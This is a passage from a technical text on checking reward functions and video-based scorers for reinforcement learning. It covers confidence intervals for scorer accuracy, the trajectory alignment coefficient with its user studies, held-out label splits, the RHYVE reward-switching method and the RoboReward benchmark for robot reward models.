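Suppose the expert labels 25 successes and 25 failures, and a prompted scorer approves 24 of the successes and 4 of the failures. It agrees with the expert on 45 of 50 episodes, so its accuracy is 90%. A standard formula for the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of labels, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

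with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For p = 0.9 and n = 50, this gives about 79% to 96%.

The two error rates are more informative than the accuracy, but each depends on only 25 labels. The scorer missed 4% of the successes (interval 1% to 20%) and approved 16% of the failures (interval 6% to 35%). Even if it had approved none of the 25 failures, the interval would still reach 13%.

These intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that later episodes come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Training breaks that assumption, as in the drawer example, because it changes both the proportion of failures and the kinds of failure. If the success rate were 5%, about three quarters of the episodes this scorer approved would be failures.

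Even when no policy is trained on the reward, a scorer's accuracy can depend heavily on where the videos come from. *RoboReward*, the benchmark for scorers of robot videos, compares two versions of a small scorer that differ only in their training data. On videos from one type of robot, their average errors were 0.80 and 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Over the whole benchmark, which covers many robots, the first version's error was 1.45 and the second's was 0.85.

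For the fresh sample, the designer should draw separately from the episodes the scorer approved and the ones it rejected. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 25 episodes drawn at random would contain only about one success. Suppose the expert instead labels 15 approved and 10 rejected episodes, and calls three of the approved ones failures. Then about 20% of the rewards go to failures, with an interval of 7% to 45%. The rejected episodes show whether the scorer is missing a whole kind of success.

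The expert's labels are imperfect too. In the Gran Turismo experiments, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents and agreed with each other 79% of the time. The VLM agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and driving data, and 63% with video alone. A scorer that matches one expert on 74% of hard comparisons may therefore be close to the best possible. Asking a second expert to judge a few of the same episodes would show how much agreement to expect.

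### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Error rates suit a scorer that outputs yes or no. Reward code produces returns on a scale of its own, so it is easier to check whether it puts episodes in the right order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It is a form of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs:

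σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In their example, a self-driving car's reward gives a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A risky policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this policy above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with most people on the other five, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

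A tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does. Suppose the expert ranks one success first, followed by three failures from best to worst. A sparse reward gives all three failures 0, so P is 3, X₀ is 3, and σ is 3 / √(6 × 3), or 0.71. That is higher than the driving reward's coefficient, although an agent might never learn from the sparse reward. The coefficient measures how well a reward agrees with the expert's ranking, so training is still needed to find out whether an agent can learn from it.

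The calculation has to use the same discount factor as training, because a different one can reverse the order of two episodes, as it did for the box in the corridor. The two episodes in a pair should also start from the same situation. Otherwise, even potential-based shaping can change their order.

The choice of episodes also matters, because episodes from a single agent may never include the situations where the reward is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the small Hungry Thirsty world, coefficients from 12 such episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. Twelve ranked episodes give 66 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since one misjudged episode affects 11 of them.

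#### Two user studies

The same researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When participants saw only the functions and the expert's ranked episodes, they picked the function that trained the better policy 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% with a plot of the two rankings. Participants also reported a lower mental workload.

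The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's own success measure, which was also used to judge the trained policies. The labels therefore had no human error and matched the final test exactly. The completion times also do not include ranking the episodes.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test using human labels in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simple game, using 15 pairs of episodes that one of the researchers had labelled. Everyone saw each episode's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

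The difference is barely significant (p = 0.042), and the groups are tiny. The control group's average and standard error are both 0.20, which is what would result if one participant landed nearly every time and the other four almost never did. It is also surprising that a single number helped so much when all participants could already check each pair, so the true effect may be smaller.

#### How many comparisons it takes

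The Gran Turismo system used the coefficient to choose which five of ten reward programs to train on. Ma and colleagues later tested whether the program with the higher coefficient produced the agent that the VLM preferred. With small sets of comparisons, the coefficient predicted this little better than guessing. Its predictions became clearly better than guessing only at around 100 comparisons, and each of their searches had collected at most 40.

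This seems to conflict with the result from 12 episodes in Hungry Thirsty, but the tasks were very different. The racing labels came from a VLM that often disagreed with people. The candidate rewards were also similar, differing mainly in their weights. After the researchers adjusted the weights, the rewards correlated almost perfectly with one of the best. With 15 graded episodes, a designer can probably reject a reward that gets the order badly wrong, but shouldn't choose between two with correlation coefficients of 0.7 and 0.8.

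### Splitting the labels

A label in the scorer's prompt can't also be used to test the scorer, because the prompt contains the answer. If a scorer correctly labels all five examples from its prompt and 36 of 45 other episodes, its accuracy on new episodes is 80%. Including the five examples would inflate that to 82%.

Choosing between prompts inflates the result much more. Suppose a designer tries ten prompts on the same 50 labels, each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 88% on average, with the extra 8 points due to luck. The labels helped choose the prompt, so they no longer give a fair estimate of its accuracy, even though none of them appears in it. The same applies to reward code. Participants given the coefficient in the landing study changed their weights 44 times on average, always against the same 15 pairs, so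 a high final coefficient on those pairs would be weak evidence of a good reward. The researchers avoided this problem by judging the rewards on the landings of newly trained agents.

The designer should therefore set the test labels aside before writing the first prompt and use them only once, after making all the choices. Related episodes should go on the same side of the split. *RoboReward* divides its recordings by task description, so no description appears in both the training and test data. When there is only one task, clips from the same episode should stay on the same side.

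Holding labels back for testing makes the estimate less precise. If a scorer agrees with the expert on 23 of 25 test labels, the interval for its agreement rate is 75% to 98%. That is wider than the interval from 50 labels, but it applies to the scorer the designer will use.

### When the ranking of rewards changes during training

Comparing rewards after only brief training can lead to choosing the wrong one. Suppose one reward gives a robot arm points for moving towards a cabinet's handle, and another gives points only for opening the cabinet. An untrained arm almost never opens the cabinet, so the first reward looks better. Once the arm can reach the handle, the first reward does little to improve the arm further, and the second becomes more useful.

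*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to detect this. The method saves the state of training at several points. From each saved state, it briefly trains one copy of the learner per candidate reward, then compares the resulting policies with the same success measure. The copies from each state start with the same skills, so differences between them come from the rewards and from chance. A comparison counts only if the winner has a clear lead and wins again when the test is repeated.

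If the same reward keeps winning these trials, the agent trains on it throughout. If a later winner reliably replaces an early one, the agent switches between them. If the results are unclear, RHYVE uses a cautious rule that doesn't force a switch. The total number of updates for the trials is the number of saved points times the number of rewards times the number of updates per trial, so four points, three rewards and 100 updates per trial take 1,200 updates.

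The main test was a simulated arm opening a cabinet, with three rewards written by people. The table gives success scores averaged over eight runs.

| Training | Highest score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward throughout | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Later reward throughout, with extra training | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.23 | 0.09 |

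The second row shows results with extra training equal to the amount RHYVE uses for its comparisons. The extra training closes most of the gap in peak score but none of the gap in final score. Even the best schedule lost more than half of its peak score, and results varied so much between runs that Wu and colleagues avoid claiming a general advantage. Three automatic rules that repeatedly selected a reward during training reached peak scores of only 0.05 to 0.11, worse than never switching.

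Rewards written by language models gave mixed results. Switching after the short warm-up raised the highest score from 0.21 to 0.64 in one set of candidates, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 in another. The researchers also chose a schedule using some random seeds and tested it on five others, which is the same precaution as holding back labels. The chosen schedule reached 0.80 for the first set. For the second, the paper reports 0.30 in one table and 0.13 in another, so it is unclear whether choosing a schedule this way helped. Two further tasks didn't show which method was better, because every method solved one and none solved the other.

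RHYVE relies on a coded success measure. If an expert judged success instead, comparing three rewards at three points in training, with five episodes each, would take 45 labels. A designer with fewer labels can still apply the main lesson, which is not to discard a reward because of a trial in which no policy had begun to succeed.

### Benchmarks for robot reward models

A designer who wants a VLM to score robot videos can consult a benchmark before using any labels. *RoboReward* tests 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. Each model is given the video and the task, and grades the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If the five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

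Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create failures. They did this in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the task. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the task is to clean the pot.
- They kept the task and cut the video short, so that the robot stops partway.

GPT-5 mini analysed the videos, planned the new tasks and checked the resulting grades. A person then checked every test example, and the researchers removed those whose grade the person didn't confirm. A thousand test episodes came from RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures that people had already graded.

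The researchers also fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples made in the same way. The table shows the errors of both fine-tuned models and some of the general models, which date from 2025.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (fine-tuned) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B (fine-tuned) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
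| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.03 | 0.93 |

Fine-tuning let a small model match or beat much larger ones. The RoboArena column is the fairer comparison because people chose those grades themselves. Elsewhere, people only confirmed or rejected grades that GPT-5 mini had helped produce, which may favour GPT-5 mini and models trained on such grades. On RoboArena, Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning lowered its error by 0.08, compared with 0.23 elsewhere.

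#### Whether benchmark accuracy predicted training success

In simulation, the researchers trained policies on three robot-arm tasks, using reward models that varied in accuracy. The reward models' accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with the policies' success (r = 0.83). They also trained a real arm on two tasks, starting from a policy learned from demonstrations, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials.

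| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The model with the lower benchmark error trained the better policy on both tasks, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that lower benchmark error predicts a better policy in general.

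The correlation in simulation is much more encouraging than the result for the "Versatile" negotiator, where two equally accurate scorers trained very different agents. One likely reason is that the simulated reward models were all one model at different stages of fine-tuning, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes and differed mainly in how many. Models from different companies may have the same average error but make very different mistakes. The policies also began with some skill, so they may have had less need to explore the strange behaviour that exposes a scorer's worst errors.

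Averages over many robots also hide large differences. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another. The similar OpenGVL leaderboard uses only successful demonstrations from six tasks, so it can't measure how often a model approves a failure. A benchmark can narrow the choice to two or three models, but designers still need labels from their own robot and task to choose between them.
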